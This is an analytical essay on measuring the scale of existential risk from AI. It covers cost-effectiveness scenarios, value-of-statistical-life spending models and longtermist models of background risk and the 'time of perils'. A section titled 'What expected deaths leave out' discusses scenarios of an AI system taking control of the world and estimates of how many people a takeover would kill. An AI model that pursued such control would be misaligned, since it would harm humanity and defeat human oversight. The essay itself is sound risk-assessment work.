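Hardly anyone cares only about people already born. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, tested a middle position that it calls the "common-sense case" for reducing existential risk. This position counts everyone who lives during the next 120 to 180 years equally and gives no weight to anyone who lives later. It assumes that population and quality of life stay near current levels or rise slightly. The report's author, Laura Duffy, based the period on when her own descendants might die. She was in her early twenties and expected any grandchildren to be born in about 40 years and to live for 80. Great-great-grandchildren might be born in 100 years and die in 180.

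If the population stayed at 8.2 billion, the next 150 years would contain about 1.2 trillion life years. That is 4.6 times the 267 billion remaining to people alive now, at 32.5 years each. The expected loss from a 5% chance of immediate extinction would be about 62 billion life years instead of 13 billion. The relative gap is wider for later dangers. In 40 years, 110 of the 150 years would still lie ahead, so extinction then would eliminate 73% as many life years as extinction today, compared with 25% in the simplified calculation that counts only people alive now.

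Rethink Priorities imagined 12 scenarios for a $100 million project. The scenarios varied in how likely the project was to have any effect, how likely that effect was to be good, how harmful a failure could be, and how much risk a success would remove. The table shows four of them, and its last column repeats the calculation with only the 267 billion life years of people alive now. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

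| Project | Risk removed per $1 billion (basis points) | Healthy years per $1,000, next 120–180 years | Years per $1,000, people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 3 | 0.8 | 88 | 21 |
| Scenario 4 | 1.6 | 188 | 43 |
| Scenario 7 | 7.2 | 844 | 192 |
| Scenario 10 | 72 | 8,525 | 1,900 |
| Bednets | – | 19 | about 19 |

Rethink Priorities treats two causes as roughly equal unless one is at least ten times better. By that rule, a project has to remove about 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion to clearly beat bednets over the longer period, or about 7 if only people alive now count. Rethink Priorities considers scenario 10 implausible, since few researchers think any available project could remove that much risk at that cost.

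These thresholds help explain why the earlier estimates disagree. Lewis assumed that $1 billion would remove about 0.013 basis points of risk, while the 2022 comparison assumed about 3.3 basis points for AI, about 250 times as much. Extending the count from people alive now to the next few generations multiplies scale by only about five. Anyone who counts no further than that therefore has more to gain from studying solvability than from deciding exactly whom to count.

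Some work for animals is even more cost-effective. Campaigns to free hens from cages save the equivalent of 73 to 1,132 healthy human years per $1,000, depending on how much a hen's welfare counts. At the upper end, they do more good per dollar than existential risk work does in any scenario that Rethink Priorities considers plausible.

Attitudes to risk also matter. In several scenarios, if a project has any effect, there is a 45% chance that it makes the danger worse. Such a project can still have a positive expected value, but a donor with even a slight aversion to wasting money or doing harm would do better to keep the money. Rethink Priorities left out how long each reduction in risk would last, and assumed that every project would help on average, which favours work on existential risk.

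### What expected deaths leave out

An AI system could take control of the world without killing everyone. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used analogies such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations to estimate how AI might affect humanity. Different ways of averaging the analogies gave a probability of 0.03% to 4% for extinction by 2070, but 16% to 26% for AI gaining control of the resources that humans now control. On these figures, most takeovers would leave survivors, and an estimate based on the probability of extinction would omit those takeovers.

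Estimates of how many people an AI takeover would kill are speculative. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a large fraction of people would die but that literal extinction is unlikely. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction. Levin argues that people would fight back, so AI systems are unlikely to kill them merely as a by-product of building factories and power plants.

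Redwood Research thinks that, for most purposes, it should make little difference whether a takeover kills 25% of people or 90%. In a present-generation estimate with a 10% chance of takeover, the expected deaths are 205 million at 25% and 738 million at 90%, a factor of 3.6. That difference could reverse a close comparison with another problem, but the choice between a 0.38% and a 5% risk matters more.

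Survivors could also lose a great deal. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of taking over, and that a takeover would immediately kill a quarter of humanity and halve everyone else's quality of life for their remaining years. The expected loss would be 6.7 billion healthy years from the deaths and another 10 billion from the harm to survivors. This total of 16.7 billion exceeds the 13 billion life years lost to a 5% risk of extinction, even though the expected deaths are half as many. The halved quality of life is a guess, since people might live comfortably under AI rule or so miserably that death would be better. QALYs may also be a poor measure of losing all political power.

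Disasters that fall short of extinction also add to expected deaths. A 5% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity would mean 41 million expected deaths, more than a 0.38% chance of extinction would. Work that makes extinction less likely would often prevent some of these disasters as well, so counting only the extinctions it prevents understates its value even to people alive now.

Lewis names other losses that life years don't measure, including the loss of things people value apart from their own welfare. Many parents would think it worse to die along with their children and grandchildren than to die and have them survive, though the parents would lose the same number of years either way. The figure of 32.5 years is also based on ordinary lifespans. If a safe transition to advanced AI would let people live much longer, everyone alive now has more to lose.

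## Putting a money value on the risk to people alive now

Expected deaths are useful for comparing AI with a disease, but governments budget in money and have to decide whether lowering a risk is worth more than the roads or hospitals the same money could pay for. Most rich countries already have a method for such choices, and several economists and philosophers have applied it to AI.

### The value of a statistical life

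Suppose 10,000 people each face an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to avoid it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This total is the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments will spend on small risk reductions per expected death avoided. It is not the price of any particular person's life, or the amount someone would accept in exchange for certain death.

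Economists find out what people would pay for a lower risk of death by surveying them or by observing what they do, such as buying bike helmets and smoke alarms or demanding higher wages for dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European ones tend to use surveys. Regulators multiply the number of deaths a rule would prevent by the value of a statistical life, discount any benefits that come later, and compare the result with the cost of the rule.

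The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, a figure it updates for inflation and real income, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). At that value, a road safety rule that would prevent 100 deaths would justify spending up to $1.42 billion.

### Jones's starting calculation

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this method to AI, valuing each life at a round $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than the United States' annual output per person, about $85,000. The total for 330 million Americans is $33 trillion, which is the probability multiplied by the stakes, with the stakes measured in dollars instead of deaths.

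The $100,000 buys a better chance of living all of one's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more, so it is less extreme than it looks. If the catastrophe could come at any time in the next two decades, people could pay $5,000 a year for 20 years, a little under 6% of output per person.

Jones also makes a comparison with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Americans cut back their economic activity in response, which reduced the country's output for the year by nearly 4%. Jones concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. An earlier model by Jones and two colleagues implied that avoiding the pandemic's deaths would have been worth 28%.

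### A model of how much to spend

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. How much people should actually spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of, in the main case, ten years. At the end of the period, a catastrophe either kills everyone or never happens. If each person spends x on safety, the risk is

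δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, N is the number of people, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. The risk never falls below (1 − φ)δ₀, however much people spend.

Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at one half, so money can remove at most half a percentage point of risk. He sets α by assuming that devoting the country's entire output to safety for one year would eliminate half of this removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. These inputs are guesses, so he also tries many other values.

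At the best level of spending, one more dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety. Let η be the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Raising x by 1% costs 0.01x. It lowers the risk δ by 0.01 × η × δ, and multiplying this by the value of a life, V, gives the benefit. Cost equals benefit when x = η × δ × V. Dividing both sides by consumption, c, and writing s for the share of income spent on safety gives Jones's condition:

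s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × (V ÷ c)

For a low-end estimate, Jones assumes a 1% risk and an η of 0.01, which means that doubling the spending would remove about 0.7% of the risk. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8% of a year's consumption, or about $1,000 per person.

The full model, in which η and δ change as people spend more, gives much larger shares.

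| Assumption | Best share of output to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
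| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The catastrophe would come after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very low or money could do little about it. According to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, 1% of American output is more than $310 billion a year. By one estimate in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024.

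But the shares in the table seem far too high. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The shares appear to be too high because the model includes the safety gained from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Counting all ten years of costs has the same effect on the best share as dividing the risk by ten. The best share then becomes zero in the main case, 8.3% for an initial risk of 5%, and 15.8% for an initial risk of 10%.

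The low-end answer of $1,000 per person also has to cover the whole ten years, so it comes to $100 a year. For 330 million Americans, that is $33 billion a year, still about 300 times what the world spent in 2024.

Jones's main conclusion can also be tested without the model. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of output, or about $100 billion a year, which comes to $1 trillion over ten years. To be worth it at $10 million per life, the spending would have to prevent 100,000 expected American deaths, which means lowering the risk by 0.03 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, that is 3% of it. This seems achievable, but the value of a statistical life is not evidence that it is.

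### The case for government spending

Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument about the combined risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. These combine to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so an average American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

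They then list measures that the US government could fund, such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. For each American, that lowers the risk of death by about 0.055 points. The benefit is

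0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The last step discounts the benefit by 7% a year for ten years. Both the 7% rate and the $7 million per life are deliberately cautious, and DOT's main figure at the time was $11.8 million per life. About 80% of the life years saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, is enough to cover the cost. With $11.8 million per life, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

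The least certain input is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our current evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. Nobody can check this judgment about solvability, but the package would still break even if the reduction were only about 0.06 points.

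AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package's roughly $320 billion in itemized costs, and biological threats account for nearly all the rest. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.15 basis points. Lewis's assumption about existential risk work in general implies a reduction of 0.13 basis points for that sum, which would almost break even. Most later estimates are far more optimistic. This test is easy to pass, though, because $7 million per life is over 1,500 times the cost of saving one with bednets.

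Shulman and Thornley also claim that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that put overwhelming weight on future generations. They argue that the most promising measures serve both governments' aims, and that further spending achieves less and less. For example, if two measures would each halve a 1% risk from engineered pathogens, the first would remove half a percentage point and the second only a quarter.

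On their view, longtermism mainly adds projects that would do little for people alive now, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilization. Governments could spend as much on these as citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the budget would be $1.65 billion a year.

The pathogen example shows why returns might diminish but not how steeply. If removing most of the risk from AI required something very expensive, such as a long delay in developing it, the two kinds of government could adopt very different policies.

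Shulman and Thornley think their approach is politically realistic because American regulators already use cost-benefit analysis. That practice is less secure than it was. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its limits on fine particles and ozone would prevent (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*, 2026). The agency called its past estimates too uncertain, though its administrator insisted that it would still consider lives saved (ABC News, 2026). An agency that rejects estimates for common air pollutants as too uncertain would be unlikely to accept one for the risk from AI.

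### Large risks and shared risks

The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. Jones's starting calculation assumes that people would pay 100 times as much to avoid a risk 100 times as large. This can't hold for very large risks. An American with 40 years to live and $56,000 a year to spend has about $2.2 million to spend in total. The assumption implies that this person would pay $5 million to avoid a 50% risk of death, which they could never afford.

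*The Economics of p(doom)* avoids this problem by estimating the share of its consumption humanity should give up every year, forever, to be certain that advanced AI is safe. The share is large even for small risks. For a 1% chance of immediate extinction plus a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, it is at least 10%, even on assumptions the paper describes as conservative. With 30% annual growth and a 3% discount rate, it is about 25%.

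With the same growth and discount rates, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption, and the formula implies that avoiding a 1% chance is worth about 19%. The first risk is ten times as large, but humanity would pay less than five times as much to avoid it, because people have less left to give up as the payment rises. Willingness to pay is therefore a poor guide to how much larger one big risk is than another. Expected deaths are a better guide because they rise in proportion to the risk.

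These shares also reflect much more than the risk to people alive now. The calculation has no end date and assumes that safe AI would make consumption grow by 5% to 40% a year. Much of the value humanity would be paying to protect therefore lies in a very rich future that most people alive now would not live to see.

A risk that everyone shares may also matter more than the same risk faced by each person separately. If a million people die in unrelated accidents, others survive them and have children, but nobody survives extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an evolutionary argument that people should be more averse to shared risks for this reason. If so, values based on wages and bike helmets are too low for AI risk. Shulman and Thornley suggest another reason to raise them. Some official guidance recommends a higher value for cancer deaths than for accidental ones because cancer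 is a worse way to die. Nobody has measured how large either adjustment should be.

### Foreigners and income

Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion estimate counts only the benefit to Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population, so it leaves out most of the people the package would protect. If every life were valued at $7 million, the benefit to the world would be about 27 times the benefit to Americans. They recognize this omission and argue that countries could share the cost. On their cautious figures, a $1 trillion project that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries.

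People in poorer countries would pay less than $7 million, though, because willingness to pay rises with income. Suppose it rises in proportion, and people in one country earn a tenth as much as Americans. A life there would be valued at $700,000, so ten deaths there would count the same as one American death. This is a bad way to compare the scale of AI risk with that of malaria, which mostly kills people in poor countries. Using one value for every life, or counting deaths or life years, avoids the distortion. Values that vary with income may still be useful for predicting what each government will spend.

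Income also changes over time. DOT's figure was $9.1 million for 2012, and the dollar value of the same risk to the same number of people has since risen 56%. Part of the increase comes from inflation and the rest from growth in real income. If AI makes people much richer, the figure will rise further even if the risk stays the same.

### Keeping scale apart from solvability

We can measure a risk's scale by how much people would pay to remove it completely, but not by how much they should spend on it, because that also depends on what the money can do. Jones's table includes three cases with the same initial risk and value of a life. The best share to spend falls from 15.8% to 7.2% when safety spending is less effective, because there is less point in paying for it, and to 12.5% when it is more effective, because people need less of it.

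Jones's assumptions about solvability imply very different benefits from adding to today's spending. If the risk is 1% and doubling current spending of $100 million a year would remove 0.7% of it, an extra $1 billion over ten years would lower the risk by about 0.7 basis points. In the full model's main case, the same $1 billion would lower it by about 0.001 basis points, some 600 times less. At $10 million per life, the first reduction would be worth over $200 billion to Americans. The second would be worth less than $400 million, which would not cover the $1 billion cost.

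*The Economics of p(doom)* calls the current underinvestment in AI safety "colossal", because humanity should be willing to pay a large share of its consumption to remove the risk but spends close to none. This comparison shows that the problem is large and receives few resources. Showing that people should spend much more would also require an estimate of how much of the risk the extra money would remove.

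## Counting future generations

The next few generations are only a small part of the future if humanity could last for millions of years. Counting everyone who might ever live, rather than only those generations, can make the estimated scale of an extinction risk anywhere from a few times to a million times larger. The size of the increase depends mostly on how dangerous later centuries will be.

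### The argument from the size of the future

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, trace the argument to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In 1984, Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. For people alive now, the first two outcomes differ far more than the last two, but Parfit thought the difference between the last two was greater overall. Civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so if 1% of people survived, nearly all of human history could still be ahead.

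The philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on this in 2013. Suppose that a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. A millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so lowering the risk of extinction by that much saves

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

or 100 million lives in expectation. If only the 8.2 billion people alive today count, the same reduction saves 82.

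*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) quotes two other estimates of the number of future lives, both by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. One is 10¹⁴, and the other, their main estimate, is 10²⁴. Reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save a million expected lives on the first estimate and ten quadrillion on the second. On Bostrom's figure, a 5% chance that AI causes extinction means an expected loss of 500 trillion future lives, over a million times the 410 million expected deaths among people alive now.

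These sums assume the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing. Average utilitarianism judges a population by its average wellbeing. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) gives the example of 10 billion people who all have a wellbeing of 1. On the average view, raising all of them to 2 is better than adding any number of new people at 1.5, because adding people would leave the average below 1.5.

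But Tarsney and Thomas also prove that average utilitarianism has different implications when a very large number of other beings exist whatever anyone chooses, such as all the people and animals of the past. Each new life then hardly changes the average, so the combined effect of new lives is nearly the sum of their separate effects, and adding a life is an improvement if that life is better than the average among those other beings. If future people would be better off than most creatures that have ever lived, an average utilitarian may also have to treat extinction as an enormous loss.

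### When danger returns every century

Multiplying by 10¹⁶ assumes that humanity has to survive the danger only once. If the danger returns every century, surviving it in this century doesn't ensure that humanity will survive it in the next.

Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this, which Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, developed further. A bibliography lists the same paper under the name Adamczewski (2017), hence the name Ord-Adamczewski model. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction in every century is r. The chance of surviving the first n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future is

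v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only 4 centuries. At 1% it is worth 99, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which add up to v/r. The gain is

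f × r × v/r = fv

If every century carries the same risk, removing this century's risk completely is worth exactly one century, however high the risk is, and halving it is worth half a century. At a 20% risk, removing it gives a fifth of the possible futures 5 more centuries each on average, while at 1% it gives a hundredth of them 100 more centuries each.

With 8.2 billion people, a century of human life contains 820 billion life years. If the risk is 5% every century, removing this century's risk saves about that many in expectation, which is about 60 times the 13 billion life years that people alive now stand to lose. But Bostrom's figure implied a factor of over a million.

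In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad concludes that people who believe existential risk is very high have less reason to think reducing it is astronomically valuable. Cutting the risk by a fixed fraction is worth the same at every level of risk, and cutting it by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Removing one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 2% in every century, but a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

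Ord thinks comparing by fractions is fairer, because each percentage point is probably harder to remove when few remain. A lower risk means a longer expected future but less room to improve the odds.

The model fits AI poorly in one respect. It uses the same r for this century and for all later ones, while the danger from AI may peak during a single transition. Suppose that AI poses a one-time risk of 10% and that everything else adds a background risk of b in every century. Without the AI risk the future would be worth v(1 − b)/b, and with it the future is worth 10% less. The scale of the AI problem is then

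0.1 × v(1 − b)/b

Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and one in six for all risks together imply a background risk of about 7.4%. If that background risk continued forever, solving AI risk would be worth 1.25 centuries. With a background risk of 0.1%, it would be worth 100 centuries. The scale of the AI problem therefore shrinks if risk from AI or other sources is high in later centuries. It grows with the probability of an AI catastrophe this century, so doubling the 10% would double the scale.

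### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is currently high expect it to fall. The time of perils is the hypothesis that it will soon drop to a very low level for good. If so, getting through the present danger is worth far more than if the risk stayed high. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after that. Surviving this century then gains, on average, this century and 999 more, so removing the 20% risk is worth 20% of 1,000 centuries, or 200 centuries. If the risk stayed at 20% in every later century, removing it this century would be worth one century.

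The result depends on how soon the danger ends and how low the risk then falls. The table gives the value, in centuries, of removing this century's 20% risk if the risk in each later century stays at 20% until the dangerous period ends. It uses Thorstad's formula, fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S, where f is the reduction, N is the length of the dangerous period in centuries, and S is the value of the safe future.

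| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2 centuries | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 5 centuries | 9 | 83 | 820 |
| 10 centuries | 4 | 28 | 269 |
| 20 centuries | 1.3 | 4 | 30 |
| 50 centuries | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A long dangerous period removes almost all of the extra value, because humanity would probably die out in a later century anyway. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% daily chance of dying. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on getting through the first day. If it lasts a year, the person is almost certain to die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

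Sittler describes two views of where the danger comes from. If most of it comes from a few causes, such as pandemics and wars between major powers, humanity would presumably have dealt with them after surviving for a thousand centuries, so a constant risk is implausible. But if people keep inventing powerful technologies, each could bring a new danger even after people have learned to live with the earlier ones. If it took 500 inventions with a 1% risk each to reach the end of this process, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of getting there.

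Thorstad finds the usual arguments for the time of perils hypothesis inconclusive. One is that humanity will become wiser and more united. If all countries united, governments would care about everyone instead of only their own citizens. Reducing the risk would then be at most 20 times as important to the government of a country with 5% of the world's people, and less than seven times as important to India's or China's. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis requires a much bigger change.

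Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model suggests that, under some conditions, existential risk rises for a while and then falls exponentially towards zero. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose by dying, so they should move labour and research into safety. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks from AI and bioterrorism grow with technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. The model's result depends on societies spending the best amount on safety, but countries prefer to let others pay for protecting everyone.

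Settling other planets would protect humanity from supervolcanoes and asteroids, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only about one in ten thousand this century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI system able to take over the Earth. Settlements light years apart would be safer, but they are probably many millennia away.

*High risk, low reward* sets aside the most relevant argument here, that AI could itself end the dangerous period. Bostrom has suggested that AI might put civilization under the control of a single entity capable of managing existential risks. If so, surviving the transition to advanced AI could be worth hundreds or thousands of centuries. But this argument requires a further assumption about what AI will be able to do, and anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible would need another reason to expect lasting safety.

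### How long a reduction lasts and how fast value grows

The reductions considered so far each last one century, but persistence, or how long a reduction in risk lasts, can be much shorter or longer. In the basic model, removing all risk for N centuries adds N centuries of value. A permanent cut to a 20% risk is worth only five ninths of a century if it removes a tenth of the risk, and 45 centuries if it removes nine tenths.

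*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written by Muñoz Morán for Rethink Priorities, rebuilds the model in years instead of centuries so that it can handle short-lived effects. In one example, the risk is about 0.22% a year for the first hundred years (20% over the century) and 0.01% a year afterwards, and humanity can last no longer than 10,000 years. Under these assumptions, halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like today's.

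The next table shows results for a project that lowers the existing risk by one part in ten thousand. "Cubic growth" means that value rises with the cube of time, as it might if humanity settled space in every direction at a steady speed. All figures are in years of a world like today's.

| How long the effect lasts | Constant risk, constant value | Time of perils, constant value | Time of perils, cubic growth |
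|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.0005 | 0.009 | 55,000 |
| 50 years | 0.005 | 0.09 | 546,000 |
| 500 years | 0.03 | 0.2 | 1.3 million |
| 2,000 years | 0.04 | 0.3 | 2.0 million |

Extending the effect from 5 years to 50 makes it about ten times as valuable in all three columns. Extending it from 50 years to 500 only slightly more than doubles the value in a time of perils, because little risk remains to remove once the danger has passed. Muñoz Morán also added a second dangerous period, which lowered the value by a little under a fifth.

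Muñoz Morán doubts that the effects of most projects last longer than 50 years. A law limiting the computing power available for AI might survive only until the next election. Even a lasting achievement may make only a temporary difference, because other people would probably have done something similar later. If an AI company adopts a safety method in 2027 that it would otherwise have adopted in 2031, the person who persuaded it added at most four years of protection.

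An assessor should account only once for how long a project's effects last. If scale is the value of removing AI risk permanently, then the limited duration of a project's effects should be counted in solvability. For example, if the risk is spread evenly over 20 years and a project removes a tenth of it for 5 of those years, the project solves a fortieth of the problem, not a tenth.

Growth in value has a far larger effect than persistence in the table, multiplying the results by about six million, but it is also a much harder assumption to justify. Thorstad points out that cubic growth would require humanity to start expanding soon and to continue in every direction for many centuries. Even with growth, removing this century's risk is worth far less if later centuries are also very risky. If the risk is 20% in every century, removing this century's risk is worth 5 centuries when value grows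 in proportion to time and about 600 when growth is cubic. With cubic growth and a constant risk of 2% per century, it would be worth 735,000 centuries.

### Thorstad's three mistakes

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) raises the same concerns as criticisms of published estimates. The first mistake is to present a change in risk over all time as though it were small. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to survive for ten million centuries. At a constant risk, even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long requires the risk to be below two in a million per century. That is about 100,000 times lower than a risk of 20%, and people today have little control over the dangers of the distant future.

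The second mistake is to ignore background risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that, without such a catastrophe, 10 billion people would live on Earth at any time for the next million years. On one of their three estimates of the risk, a life year cost $18 to $50, compared with Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 for global health charities. Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 if the total risk from all sources is 20% a century, and to between $35,000 and $100,000 if, in addition, the spending lowers the biological risk only this century.

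If the total risk is 1% a century, though, the cost is $18 to $50 for a permanent reduction and $1,800 to $5,000 for a reduction this century. So correcting for background risk alone changes the cost several hundredfold in one case and hardly at all in the other.

The third mistake is to assume there will be as many people as the available space can support. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak this century at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save at most about 300 future lives in expectation, instead of Bostrom's 100 million.

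Thirty billion people who each live for 80 years would have 2.4 trillion life years. Adding the 267 billion that people alive now have left brings the total to about 2.7 trillion. That is ten times the present generation's remaining life years and a little over twice the total for the next 150 years at today's population. If this projection is right, the longtermist framing adds surprisingly little to counting only the next few generations.

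A trend in birth rates may not last for centuries, because subgroups that have many children might come to make up more of the population, or technology might make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly even in the groups where it is highest, and that washing machines and disposable diapers did not stop the decline. But Thorstad accepts that a population of digital minds programmed to value expansion might come much closer than humans would to filling the available space.

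The speed of expansion matters even if humanity settles the stars. Christian Tarsney's model compares spending a million dollars on global health with spending it on preventing extinction over the next thousand years. If settlement spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, preventing extinction does more good as long as the risk after that period is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad instead assumes that each new colony takes a thousand years to mature before anyone moves on, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15% a century.

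If we live in a time of perils, most of the first two criticisms fail, because the very low later risk makes a long future likely if humanity survives the present danger. The third criticism still applies, because humanity could be perfectly safe and still have few children.

### A small chance of a long, safe future

Nobody has to be sure that a time of perils is real for it to dominate the calculation. Suppose that you are 99% confident that the risk will stay at 20% a century, and give a 1% chance to its falling to 0.01% after this century. Removing this century's risk is then worth

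0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2,000 ≈ 21 centuries

Nearly all of that comes from the possibility you think unlikely. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell uses this reasoning to argue that showing a high-stakes model to be improbable isn't enough to show that the stakes are low. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar reply to Thorstad in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If there's a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity reaches it after avoiding today's danger, the value of avoiding that danger falls only a hundredfold, which makes little difference to an estimate that began with 10⁵² future lives.

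For the expected value to stay small, a person's credence has to shrink at least as fast as the stakes grow. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the later risk will be 0.01% a century would have to think there is no more than about a 0.01% chance that it will be one in a million a century. Bentham's Bulldog sees no good reason why probabilities should fall so neatly.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (December 2025), Thorstad replies that strong claims about the future deserve tiny probabilities until somebody argues for them. The highest estimates require the risk to be 10% to 20% now, to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and to stay that low without exception for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad does not think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a dictator who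 tortures every living being for a very long time, and the only way to choose between such scenarios is to compare how plausible they are.

Thorstad also warns against using the same defence repeatedly. A longtermist might give a 1% chance to lasting safety, another 1% to a huge population, and so on. Twelve such factors multiply to 10⁻²⁴, which would reduce Greaves and MacAskill's 10²⁴ lives to one.

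Yetter-Chappell answered that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works. Thorstad had called the case for a time of perils inconclusive in the original paper, and an inconclusive case can still justify a probability high enough to matter. Yetter-Chappell also finds a time of perils much more credible than the tortures. This logic seems right, so the remaining disagreement is about how large the probability is. A moderate version doesn't need an extreme assumption, since a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% a century also gives about 21 centuries. But getting from there to millions of centuries takes much bolder claims.

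Some people think that tiny probabilities of vast rewards shouldn't guide decisions at all. In one thought experiment, an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward, which Pascal thinks very unlikely but not impossible. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020) describes a mugger who does the same by citing research on existential risk. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the probabilities involved aren't so small. They suggest at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of well-directed spending would prevent an AI catastrophe, and people wear seat belts against smaller risks. Thorstad answers that the chance of the full reward is lower, because it also requires a long, safe and populous future.

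### Whether humanity would recover from a smaller disaster

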